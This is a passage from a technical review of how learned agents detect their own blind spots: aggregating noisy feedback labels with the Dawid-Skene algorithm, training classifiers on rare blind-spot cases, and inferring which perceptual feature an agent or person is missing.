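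If an oracle judges the agent's actions directly and makes no mistakes, it never labels an action at a safe observation unacceptable, so a single unacceptable label proves that the observation is a blind spot.

Acceptable labels can only lower the probability. Let α be the share of all observations that are blind spots, and let r be the chance that a visit to a blind spot produces an unacceptable label. After n acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones, Bayes' rule gives

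P(blind spot) = α(1 − r)ⁿ / [α(1 − r)ⁿ + (1 − α)].

If α = 0.1 and a blind spot shows up on 20% of visits, the chance that it stays hidden for ten visits is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and ten clean labels reduce the probability of a blind spot from 10% to 1.2%. If it shows up on only 1% of visits, it stays hidden for ten visits about 90% of the time, and the same ten labels reduce the probability only to 9%. The agent would need about 220 clean labels to reach 1.2%.

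The formula also assumes that the visits are independent. An agent that follows one van for ten time steps collects ten acceptable labels, but because they all concern the same van, they provide about as much evidence as one label. At r = 0.2, one acceptable label leaves an 8% probability that the state is a blind spot.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The agent doesn't know α or r. With raw demonstrations, it also doesn't know f, the chance that a visit to a safe observation produces an unacceptable label through a harmless mismatch. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate all three from the labels, using an algorithm from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Dawid and Skene designed it for patient records, where the answers contain errors and the true answers are unknown.

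The model has two parts. The prior, α, is the share of observations that are blind spots. The confusion matrix gives the probability of each label for each true class:

| | Acceptable label | Unacceptable label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe observation | 1 − f | f |
| Blind spot | 1 − r | r |

In the usual application, many people label the same items and each has a separate matrix, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use one matrix because a single oracle provides all the labels.

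The algorithm starts with a crude guess, which is that the probability of a blind spot equals the share of unacceptable labels on the observation's list. It then alternates between two steps. In the M step, it takes the current probabilities as correct and computes α, r and f from them. In the E step, it takes α, r and f as correct and recomputes the probability for each observation. With u unacceptable and a acceptable labels, this is

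P(blind spot) = α rᵘ(1 − r)ᵃ / [α rᵘ(1 − r)ᵃ + (1 − α) fᵘ(1 − f)ᵃ].

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Here are two rounds for four kinds of vehicle, each with ten labels from raw demonstrations:

| Observation | Unacceptable labels | Starting guess | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Truck | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
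| Bus | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Large white vehicle | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The starting guesses add up to 0.6 blind spots among four observations, so α is 0.15. To find r, the algorithm weights each label by the probability that it belongs to a blind spot. The weights add up to 6 labels, of which 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.8 are unacceptable, so r is 0.30. The remaining 34 labels belong to safe observations, and 4.2 of them are unacceptable, so f is about 0.12.

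The E step uses the labels to update the probability of a blind spot. Before any labels, the odds of a blind spot are 0.15 to 0.85, or 0.176. Each unacceptable label multiplies the odds by r/f, about 2.43, and each acceptable label multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f), about 0.80. The large white vehicle has four unacceptable labels and six acceptable ones, so its odds are about 1.6, a probability of 0.61. The single mismatches for the truck and the bus now look like harmless differences in driving.

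The starting guess also determines which class is which. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that swapping the two classes, along with their error rates, fits the labels equally well, so the labels alone cannot identify the classes. Enough observations must also have several labels. If each had only one, the only useful number in the data would be the overall share of unacceptable labels, which cannot determine three unknowns. With one shared matrix, at least some observations need three or more labels.

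### What direct feedback rules out

Corrections and reviewed demonstrations contain no mismatch noise, so a safe observation never gets an unacceptable label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues build this into the algorithm by fixing the safe row of the matrix at 100% acceptable and 0% unacceptable, which leaves only α and r to estimate.

If the labels in the table had come from corrections, the truck, the bus and the large white vehicle would all be blind spots with certainty, because the oracle objected at least once to each. Only the small car would still need an estimate. Applying the same constraint to raw demonstrations would be a mistake, because the agent would then treat an observation as a blind spot if the demonstrator ever acted differently there.

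The constraint also works only if the oracle never objects by mistake. One false objection flags a safe observation permanently, however many acceptable labels follow, so the safe observations visited most often are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. If a person wrongly objects to 1% of acceptable actions, a safe observation has a 63% chance of at least one false objection after 100 visits.

Leaving f free avoids this, but each objection is then weaker evidence of a blind spot. At a false-objection rate of 2%, one objection raises the probability of a blind spot from 10% to about 55% if the agent's action is unacceptable on 20% of visits, but only to 14% if it is unacceptable on 1% of visits.

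Both versions of the algorithm use one value of r for every blind spot. If most blind spots show up on 20% of visits, the algorithm will learn an r close to 0.2. It will then assign a 1.2% probability of a blind spot to anything with ten clean labels. For a vehicle that is an ambulance once in a hundred visits, the correct probability is 9%. The algorithm is therefore most likely to mistakenly clear the blind spots that show up least often. *Noisy-Label Calibration* warns more generally that a single correction may fail when error rates vary from case to case.

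### Majority vote and no aggregation

The simplest alternative is to take whichever label is more common. This works badly for blind spots because most labels at a typical blind spot are acceptable. If a blind spot gets an unacceptable label on 20% of visits, six or more labels out of ten will be unacceptable only 0.6% of the time, and collecting more labels makes an unacceptable majority even less likely.

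Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the Dawid-Skene algorithm with majority vote and with no aggregation, in which every label goes to the classifier as a separate training example. They ran the comparison 25 times in Catcher, using mismatch labels. They scored each method on the observations it had labels for, giving more weight to those the agent visits often.

With randomly chosen states, the Dawid-Skene algorithm did much better than either majority vote or no aggregation, whether the oracle was strict or lenient. Majority vote labeled most observations safe, and without aggregation the system estimated the frequency of blind spots poorly. With demonstrations, the algorithm still did well against both alternatives under a strict oracle. Under a lenient oracle, which produces many harmless mismatches, it did much better than no aggregation but no better than majority vote.

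Studies of human labelers have found a similar advantage. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 16 two-class datasets. On average, majority vote recovered 73% of the rarer class and the Dawid-Skene algorithm recovered 81%. But on the two datasets with fewer than five labels per item, both recovered about 68%. This casts some doubt on one reason Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave for choosing the algorithm, that it works well on sparse data.

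A few labels per item can be enough even when labelers make one kind of error more often than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, the Dawid-Skene algorithm was right 88% of the time and majority vote 79%. However, the algorithm could estimate how reliable each of the twelve simulated annotators was. A blind-spot system with one oracle and one shared confusion matrix can't benefit from such differences in reliability.

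Singer and colleagues also tested methods designed for rare classes. Their own method, CC-Rasch, estimates how hard each item is to label and how well each annotator recognizes each class. It recovered 86% of the rarer class on average, as did an older method called PLAT. On a product-classification dataset with three labels per item, CC-Rasch raised recall of the rarer class from 64% to 83% compared with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, but the F1-score averaged over both classes fell from 0.84 to 0.71. In a blind-spot model, a similar trade-off would mean fewer missed blind spots but more unnecessary requests for help.

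### Training a classifier on rare examples

After aggregation, each visited observation has an estimated class and a confidence, but the classes are imbalanced. Out of 1,000 observations, perhaps 50 are blind spots. A classifier that labels every observation safe would then be 95% accurate without finding any blind spots.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first set aside 30% of the data, which in this example leaves about 35 blind spots and 665 safe observations for training. They oversample the blind spots, repeating each one about 19 times, so that the two classes are the same size. They then train a random forest on these data. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each trained on a random sample, that vote on the answer. To choose the forest's settings, they try random combinations and keep the one with the best F1-score on data held back from training.

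Oversampling keeps the forest from ignoring blind spots, but it also inflates the scores. If 5% of the original observations in a region were blind spots, half the examples there are blind spots in the balanced data, so the forest gives the region a score of about 0.5.

The researchers choose the threshold t using the 30% they set aside, which still has the original proportions. The system scores those 300 observations and sets t so that the share it flags equals the Dawid-Skene estimate of α. If that estimate is 5%, it flags the 15 observations with the highest scores. This corrects the number of alarms, but a score of 0.5 still doesn't mean a 50% chance of a blind spot.

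Each training example's weight is proportional to the algorithm's confidence in its label, which can be far too high. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), the Dawid-Skene algorithm was more than 99% confident about 92% of the items in one set of safety ratings and 98% in another, although people had genuinely disagreed about many of them. The algorithm assumes that each item has one true answer and attributes disagreement to annotator error. This assumption is more reasonable for blind spots, because their definition gives each observation one true answer. But if the algorithm is nearly certain about every label, the weights are almost equal, and unreliable labels influence the forest about as much as reliable ones.

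### How a wrong prior undoes a good classifier

Because α sets the number of alarms, a wrong estimate of α can cause errors even when the classifier ranks observations perfectly. Suppose 30 of 300 observations are blind spots, and a forest scores every blind spot higher than every safe observation. If the algorithm estimates α at 3% instead of 10%, the system flags only the top 9 observations and misses 21 blind spots. If it estimates 20%, the system flags 60 observations and finds every blind spot, but it also makes 30 needless requests for help.

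This happened when Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested imperfect oracles. Until then, their demonstrator had always taken the best action. They now let it pick at random among all acceptable actions, as a person with varied habits might. They also tried an agent that had trained in the simulator for only a limited time. The results below are for Catcher, with 50,000 labels from raw demonstrations:

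| Demonstrator | Agent's training | Aggregation accuracy | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward with help available | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | Full | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Any acceptable action | Full | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Best action | Limited | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Any acceptable action | Limited | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

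When the agent was fully trained, aggregation was nearly twice as accurate with the less careful demonstrator. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random blind spot above a random safe observation, also rose from 0.6, barely better than guessing, to 0.96. But the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7.

With plenty of labels, the Dawid-Skene algorithm identifies blind spots in Catcher more accurately when the demonstrator has varied habits than when it always takes the best action. A demonstrator that always takes the best action always agrees with the agent on the left side of the screen, which works as it did in training, but sometimes differs harmlessly on the right. The algorithm can only form two classes, so it separates the observations with no mismatches from everything else and groups many safe observations with the blind spots. A varied demonstrator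 occasionally disagrees with the agent everywhere, including on the left. Safe observations then all have a similar, moderate share of mismatches and blind spots have a much higher share, so the algorithm separates the two correctly. With few labels, the varied demonstrator made aggregation less accurate.

The reward fell because the algorithm now underestimated α. The system set its threshold to match this low estimate, so it flagged too few observations and let the agent steer under bad fruits without asking for help. More labels made this worse because the algorithm became more confident in its classifications while its estimate of α stayed too low. With the optimal demonstrator, by contrast, the algorithm had misclassified many safe observations as blind spots, and these false alarms protected the agent. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave the system the true value of α, the varied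 demonstrations led to much more reward than the optimal ones.

No real agent knows the true α, so the proposed method mixes two kinds of data. The agent uses 33% of its labels on optimal demonstrations, only to estimate α, and the other 67% on varied demonstrations, to aggregate labels and train the classifier. This gave much better reward than varied demonstrations alone. But it works partly because optimal demonstrations give a cautious estimate of α, which is safer than the underestimate it replaces but not necessarily more accurate. In another task, the error may not go the same way.

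The agent with limited training earned the highest reward, 53.9, when it learned from optimal demonstrations. It often chose poor actions even where nothing was wrong, so many safe observations produced only mismatches, and the agent asked for help about half the time. Requests for help did not reduce the measured reward. A badly trained agent also has an advantage in Catcher, because it doesn't reliably get under the fruit and so is less likely to end up under a bad one.

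Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that relaxing both assumptions together worked better than relaxing either alone. Their results support this for aggregation accuracy, which was highest at 0.944, and for the number of requests, which was lowest, but not for reward or the F1-scores.

### Labels from real people

Ramakrishnan and colleagues left studies with real users to future work, which is common in the field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 that learn from human preferences. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of these algorithms on people other than themselves.

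Simulated and human judgments can differ a lot, even in simple tasks. In a navigation experiment in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), the two differed 30% of the time. One likely reason is that the simulated judge rejected paths that ended just outside the target region, while people often accepted them. A simulated oracle that accepts every action within a fixed margin of the best one may differ from people in the same way.

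People also respond late, by varying amounts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

A late correction puts the unacceptable label on the wrong observation and leaves an acceptable label on the one where the mistake happened. If the system has fixed f at zero, it will treat the observation labeled unacceptable as a certain blind spot, even if it is safe.

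In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) marked every action in the 30 time steps before an intervention as unacceptable and got poor results, probably because the window contained good actions as well as bad ones. Their own method instead asks human experts to rate afterwards how late each intervention was, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to an unavoidable crash, and uses the ratings to work out which actions were bad. On a simulated highway, 34% of its drives ended in a crash or with the car off the road, compared with 85% for a standard method that only imitates the corrections. With less precise ratings, 58% of its drives ended this way.

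Zhu and colleagues also directly measured how delays in the expert's interventions affect reward, using a simulated expert and a humanoid robot. They trained the standard method on three datasets of equal size with different delays. Reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones.

Another problem is that an interruption may not be a judgment of the latest action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm for about 200,000 time steps in total. The robot's actions were about as good when people stepped in as when they didn't. The difference was that the robot had stopped making progress when people stepped in. A driving agent that passes an ambulance at full speed is making good progress, so a supervisor who waits for signs of trouble might not react.

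This also affects which methods look best in simulation. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by how well they worked with real people. They got the same ranking with a simulated person who intervened when progress stalled, but a less similar one with a simulated person who judged each action by its value, much as the oracle in the blind-spot experiments does.

The labels may also change as the agent improves. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seemed more competent. Zhu and colleagues instead expect people to trust a better agent more and react later. In either case, r and f would drift during data collection, but the Dawid-Skene algorithm estimates one fixed value for each.

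People are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of these cells. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because voting makes the more likely answer even more likely. If three people are each independently right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p when p is below one half.

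A supervisor who misses half of the agent's errors halves r. In the earlier example, r would fall from 20% to 10%, and ten clean labels would leave a 3.7% probability of a blind spot instead of 1.2%. An algorithm that estimates r from the labels can allow for this if the supervisor misses errors at random. But if the supervisor never notices one kind of ambulance, every label for that blind spot will be clean, however long the supervision lasts.

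Epping and colleagues found ways to reduce such misses in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. People also labeled images with known answers and got feedback on those. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced the misses of the group as a whole.

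The largest improvement came from recalibrating the group's average probability, p, with the formula

ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a · ln[p / (1 − p)] + b,

where the images with known answers determine a and b. With 20% cancerous cells in the feedback, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28%. Groups who gave probabilities missed about 9% after recalibration, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Applying the formula to each person separately was not enough, and actually increased the misses of individuals.

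The same formula could turn the random forest's inflated scores back into probabilities. In the example with 19 copies of each blind spot, a would be 1 and b would be −ln 19. Correcting a supervisor's bias is harder because it requires situations where someone already knows whether the agent's action was acceptable. Engineers could mix recordings of known errors into a supervisor's shift, which might also keep the supervisor alert.

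Adding more supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example in which three language models vote on a label. Two of them share training data and prompts, so they tend to make the same errors. A Dawid-Skene-style calculation counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and reaches the wrong answer, even when given each model's correct error rates. Human supervisors who all overlook the same ambulances would mislead a blind-spot model in the same way. As each one added more clean labels, the estimated probability of a blind spot would fall toward zero.

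## Finding out which feature is missing

A blind-spot model can flag large white vehicles as risky without showing why. That is enough for the agent to ask for help, but an engineer who wants to repair the agent needs to know which feature it is missing. If the agent sees flashing lights but ignores them, it needs retraining with ambulances, but if it can't detect the sound of a siren, it needs a new sensor. An engineer who knows only that the agent makes mistakes near large white vehicles might buy a better distance sensor, which wouldn't fix the problem.

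Sometimes an agent makes errors even though no feature is missing. In 2021, Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave this as a reason to separate the causes of errors. Someone who can't perceive a distinction needs an extra sensor or a warning light, while someone who perceives it and still makes mistakes may need practice or reminders.

### Imitating the person

Two years earlier, Ramakrishnan and colleagues looked for missing features in recordings of a person doing the agent's task. In their simulated highway task, the agent senses 106 features: 5 for its lane, 27 each for the nearest cars, trucks and ambulances, and 20 for trees. The training simulator had no ambulances, and the agent's policy doesn't use the 27 ambulance features.

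A program first fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature a weight, to predict the person's actions from everything the agent senses. It then keeps the features whose weights aren't zero. These should include ambulance features, because people drive differently near ambulances, but not tree features, which don't help predict what the person does.

Some of the surviving features may only repeat information the agent already uses. For example, an agent may judge the distance to the next car with a proximity sensor, while the imitation relies on a camera-based car detector. The camera feature is new to the agent but adds little information, and treating it as missing would make ordinary traffic look like a blind spot.

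To remove such duplicates, the program combines the agent's own features with the ones from the imitation and measures how accurately the combined set predicts the person's actions. It then leaves out each added feature in turn and retrains. If accuracy doesn't fall, the program drops that feature, and it repeats the process until removing any remaining added feature would reduce accuracy. For example, if the full set predicts 95% of a driver's actions, the program drops the camera's car detector if accuracy is still 95% without it, but keeps the feature for flashing lights if accuracy falls to 90% without that.

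Removing features one at a time can go wrong when several matter only in combination. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the program kept enough features to perform well in their tests. A more basic limit is what the recordings include. If the driver never meets an ambulance, or ignores it, the recordings contain no evidence for keeping the ambulance's lights as a feature.

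The missing feature, or something that correlates with it, must already be among the agent's inputs. The researchers give the example of a noisy feature that picks out 30% of ambulances. The agent could learn to hand over control for those but would still drive past the rest.

### Blind spot or human slip

Once the program has a list of ignored features that matter to people, it can interpret an action mismatch without asking anyone. It compares the agent's action with the one the imitation predicts for the person. When the two differ, the program checks whether any listed feature is present. If so, it labels the situation a blind spot. Otherwise, it treats the mismatch as a human error and labels the agent's action safe.

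So the agent gets a blind-spot label if the driver would change lanes with an ambulance close behind and the agent would not, but it doesn't get one if the driver would change lanes on an empty road. The Dawid-Skene algorithm from the previous section uses only the number of mismatches, so it can't determine the cause of any particular one.

The rule works only if the list is right. If the program wrongly dropped the lights from it, it would blame every mismatch at an ambulance on human error and label the agent's action safe each time, exactly where the agent fails.

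### Red trees

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested what happens without this stage. They made all the trees green in the simulator and red in the world, then trained the blind-spot models on every feature the agent senses. The models associated red trees with the agent's blind spots. Because red trees were everywhere, the system always gave the human control, including near trucks, where the simulated human in this experiment also had blind spots.

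The same thing happened in a version of Catcher with 20 irrelevant texture features. The agent had trained on fruits of a single size and learned to ignore size, the feature it needed. In both tasks, the full method learned to ignore the distractors. With enough demonstrations, it earned about as much reward as the best possible division of control between the agent and the human.

This is good evidence that an agent shouldn't treat every difference from its simulator as a warning, but these distractors were easy to rule out because they were unrelated to the person's choices. If ambulances were common only on streets with red trees, tree color would help predict when drivers pull over, so the imitation might keep it as a feature.

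### Inferring what someone else cannot see

The 2021 paper reverses the roles by having an observer who knows the true state and the best policy diagnose the errors of an actor, which can be a person or a program. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call their method the Generative Error Model because it describes how errors arise and then infers their causes.

The model has two unknowns. One is a mask, b, a list of zeros and ones in which a 1 means that the actor can't observe that feature. The other is the noise level, η, the probability that the actor picks an action at random. For each decision, the model assumes the following:

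1. The mask removes the hidden features from the true state.
2. The actor fills the gaps with some assumption, for example that a large white vehicle is a van.
3. The actor takes the best action for this imagined state with probability 1 − η, and a random action otherwise.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of every combination of mask and noise level, given the recorded actions a₁, a₂, … in states s₁, s₂, …:

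P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) P(η) Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, b, η).

The product includes all the recorded actions, so a mask becomes more probable when it makes the whole record more likely. A mask that hides the flashing lights predicts that a driver will pass ambulances but handle everything else correctly.

The first test used a 10-by-10 grid containing one object, which the agent should collect if green and avoid if red. The state had three features: the horizontal distance to the object, the vertical distance, and its color. The agent was color-blind, behaved as if every object were green, and acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 data points, the model assigned a 70% probability to the true mask, which hid only color. There are eight possible masks, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

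The model estimated the noise level poorly, putting the most probability on 40%, the highest value it allowed, when the truth was 10%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that a high noise level can easily account for almost any error. Estimating the noise still helped. When they raised the agent's true noise to 30% and fixed the model's value at 1%, the model could fit the random actions only by inferring extra hidden features. When the noise level was free to vary, it recovered the true mask.

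### Salt and sugar

The second test was the kitchen study described earlier, in which people cooked from memory with salt and sugar they couldn't tell apart. Participants had two minutes to learn a menu of three dishes, then prepared 25 orders. After every five orders, they had another minute to look at the menu. The researchers recorded 2,420 actions.

The search was also limited to which ingredient was at each of 14 locations in the kitchen, with at most three of these features hidden. That leaves 470 possible masks, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. The model found the exact mask, in which the locations of the salt and the sugar were both hidden, about 30% of the time. It also identified sugar as the ingredient that people most likely believed was in the salt's place.

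A version with the noise fixed at 1% did very poorly here too, because it again attributed ordinary forgetfulness to hidden features. Fixing the noise at 20%, close to the true rate of other mistakes, worked about as well as estimating it.

Thirty percent is far above chance, but a kitchen designer who relied on one participant's result would usually get the wrong mask. A nearly right mask, such as one that includes the salt but not the sugar, counts as wrong, so the score may understate how useful the answers are. Combining several participants' results might help, because they all used the same unlabeled jars but each forgot different things.

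### Why noise can hide a missing feature

Suppose a driver passes three ambulances without pulling over. Either the lights are hidden from this driver, or the driver sees them and slipped three times. Let e be the chance of a wrong action through noise. A driver who can't see the lights passes each ambulance with probability 1 − e, and one who can see them does so with probability e. The record therefore favors the hidden feature by a factor of

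((1 − e) / e)³.

This is about 118,000 for a careful driver with e = 0.02 and about 13 for an erratic one with e = 0.3. If the observer initially thought there was a 1% chance that the lights were hidden, the same three errors raise that estimate to 99.9% for the careful driver but only to about 11% for the erratic one.

In practice, the observer doesn't know e either and has to estimate it from the driver's other decisions. If most of the recorded decisions involve ambulances, the observer has few others to estimate it from, and a high noise level with no hidden feature may fit the data nearly as well as a hidden feature with little noise. Ramakrishnan and colleagues recommend strong prior assumptions in such cases, for instance about how often a trained driver makes mistakes.

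Some causes of error can't be told apart even with more data. A driver who sees the lights but never learned to pull over behaves just like one who can't see them, and the model would infer a hidden feature in both cases. The noise term can't account for the failure to pull over, because it covers only random errors and this one happens every time. The observer would have to check separately whether the driver notices the lights.

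The method can find a missing feature even when it is not among the actor's inputs, which imitation from the agent's own inputs cannot do. The feature must be among the observer's inputs, however, so an observer with no feature for emergency vehicles could not identify it as the one the driver lacks.

### Testing whether the state is complete

An agent can also look for signs of a missing feature in its own records, without human help. If the past helps predict what happens next even when the current state and action are known, the state description lacks the Markov property and leaves something out.

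In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020), Shi, Wan and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. One learned model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another predicts the previous state and action from the same information. The test multiplies the two models' errors and averages the products, using many random transformations of the data to detect nonlinear as well as linear relationships. If the state is complete, the averages should be close to zero. If they are too large to be due to chance, the previous state and action contain information about the next state that the current state and action lack.

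Shi and colleagues applied the test to records from six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. The state for each hour contained blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. They added earlier hours to the state one at a time until the test no longer rejected it. The p-values for one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so the researchers chose four hours, using a threshold of 0.01. Of the ten history lengths they tried, four hours gave the dosing policy with the best estimated value, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one hour.

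They also tried a puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent can listen for it, hearing the correct side 70% of the time. The observations never include the tiger's true location. At a significance level of 10%, the test rejected the state description well over half the time in nearly all the settings. When the researchers added the true location to the state, the rejection rate fell to about 10%, as expected by chance.

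The test can therefore detect that a feature is missing even if that feature isn't among the inputs, but it can't identify the feature. Shi and colleagues could add the tiger's location only because they had designed the puzzle. The test also misses some omissions. If each encounter with a large white vehicle lasts a single time step, and nothing earlier affects whether it is an ambulance, the past doesn't help predict what happens next and the description passes. It fails only if earlier records help reveal the hidden difference, as they might if an ambulance stuck behind the car caused a penalty at several steps in a row and the agent recorded the penalties. A description tested on data from a simulator without ambulances would pass in any case.

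### Feedback that looks inconsistent

A person who responds to something outside the agent's state description will seem unpredictable to it. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) use this as a signal that a feature is missing. In one example, a delivery robot asks for permission to open closed doors and gets approval about half the time. Once the robot includes door size in its state description, it can see that the person always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones.

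In one approach, a robot plans with a set of active features. It can also sense a set of inactive features, but leaves them out to keep planning manageable. When it has met a situation at least 30 times and still can't predict the person's response, it looks for the inactive features that correlate best with the responses. It then retrains its predictor with a candidate feature on three quarters of the data, and permanently adds the feature to the active set if accuracy improves enough on the rest.

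On a simulated campus, the robot at first knew only how much traffic was at a crosswalk and whether a door was open. The simulated person also considered visibility at the crosswalk, the size of the door, and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. Basich and colleagues included decoys, which make this a harder test than the red trees. In one building, the color of a door always matched its size, and the type of street matched the visibility with a single exception. When the robot made deliveries between random rooms, it added only the features the person used. It came to choose the right amount of human involvement in almost every state, while a robot with fixed features improved by only a few percentage points.

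When the robot made the same delivery every time, it never found the missing crosswalk feature. It used only one crosswalk, where visibility never changed, so it had nothing to compare.

Rare events are also a problem for this approach. If one large white vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, a person will approve 99.5% of the time when the agent drives on, and the few disapprovals will look like occasional mistakes. In the campus simulation, 5% of the feedback was random, and a threshold that filters out that much noise would also filter out the disapprovals caused by ambulances.

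Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) prove in *Competence-Aware Systems* that the robot will eventually be able to predict the person's feedback in every situation if it can sense every feature the person uses, the person is consistent, and each situation comes up often enough. The proof therefore assumes that the missing feature is already among the robot's inputs, even if it is inactive.

The missing feature also has to be one the agent should respond to. The 2022 paper describes a self-driving car that waits safely behind an obstacle, but the person inside takes over because other drivers are queuing behind the car. Adding the queue to the state would make the takeovers predictable, but it wouldn't show that waiting was a mistake. The researchers also studied overrides by two safety drivers in a real prototype and found that the features associated with interventions differed clearly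 between the drivers.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

Robots usually learn what people want by choosing weights for features they already have. A robot carrying a cup might weigh efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. If someone pushes its arm away from a person standing nearby, the robot will pick whichever weighting best fits the push, even if none fits well.

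Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features explain the input at all. For a weighting θ, the probability of a human demonstration is proportional to

e^(−β × cost of the demonstration under θ).

The robot estimates the feature weighting θ together with β, which describes how closely the person's motions fit that weighting. At β = 0 the motions look random, and at high β they look nearly perfect. When a demonstration kept the cup close to the table, the robot put most of the probability on the correct weighting and a high β. When a real person gave a less exact version of that demonstration, β was lower but the weighting was still right. When a perfect demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, the robot spread the probability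 over all the weightings at the lowest values of β, because distance from the body was not among its three features. The robot can take that as a sign that a feature is missing.

This works even if the feature is not in the robot's inputs, but it doesn't reveal what the feature is. It also has the same weakness as the Generative Error Model. Bobu and colleagues warn that the robot may explain an input fairly well with the features it has and mistake a missing one for slight noise. This happens more easily when the robot has more features to choose from.

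Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, it can ask a person to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues introduced the feature trace, in which a person moves the robot from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and draws it away in several directions. A neural network, φ, then learns to give earlier states in each trace higher values than later ones. A trace of 20 states contains 190 such comparisons, so a few traces provide a lot of training data.

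The network can build a feature that isn't on the robot's list from raw measurements, such as the positions of joints and objects, but only if those measurements contain the necessary information. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested the method on a task where that information was missing. Their robot had to avoid a laptop while carrying an open cup, but not while carrying a closed one. The original network had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both, just as the driving agent learns one action for ambulances and vans.

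Ngui and colleagues also addressed a problem similar to the decoys. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other, and none of the networks they tested could learn from such traces which object mattered. They therefore let the person move the laptop while the robot repeated the same motion. With these edits, one of their networks learned approximately the right feature. The researchers generated the traces themselves, so it is still unclear how well other people would teach the robot this way.

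### Asking about a particular feature

A robot can ask a more direct question if it can name the feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. Someone who cares about keeping a cup upright will do so every time, so the tilt hardly varies. If the distance to a laptop varies a lot, the person may not care about it, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account.

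The candidate features must already be on a list. A language model first removes those that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to a fork, so that the robot doesn't waste the person's time. In simulation, this approach needed fewer extra demonstrations to recover the person's true preferences than asking about random features did.

Merker and colleagues also had 12 people teach a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved its learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. When it gave no guidance or showed what it would currently do, the learned reward got slightly worse. People didn't find teaching less work when the robot named the feature, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

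The robot in this study always named the right feature, so the result supports asking the question but doesn't test whether the robot can work out which question to ask. Much of the benefit also came from giving the named feature more weight when learning from people's demonstrations, which the robot could do because it knew which feature they had been told to attend to. Without this weighting, the reward got worse even when the robot had named the feature.

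Searching for features with high variation works for those that people handle inconsistently, but it could miss an ambulance's flashing lights. In recordings with no emergency vehicles, a detector for flashing lights always reads zero. Under this method, that constant reading looks the same as one from a driver paying close attention to the lights.

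## Search methods from classifiers and their use with sequential agents

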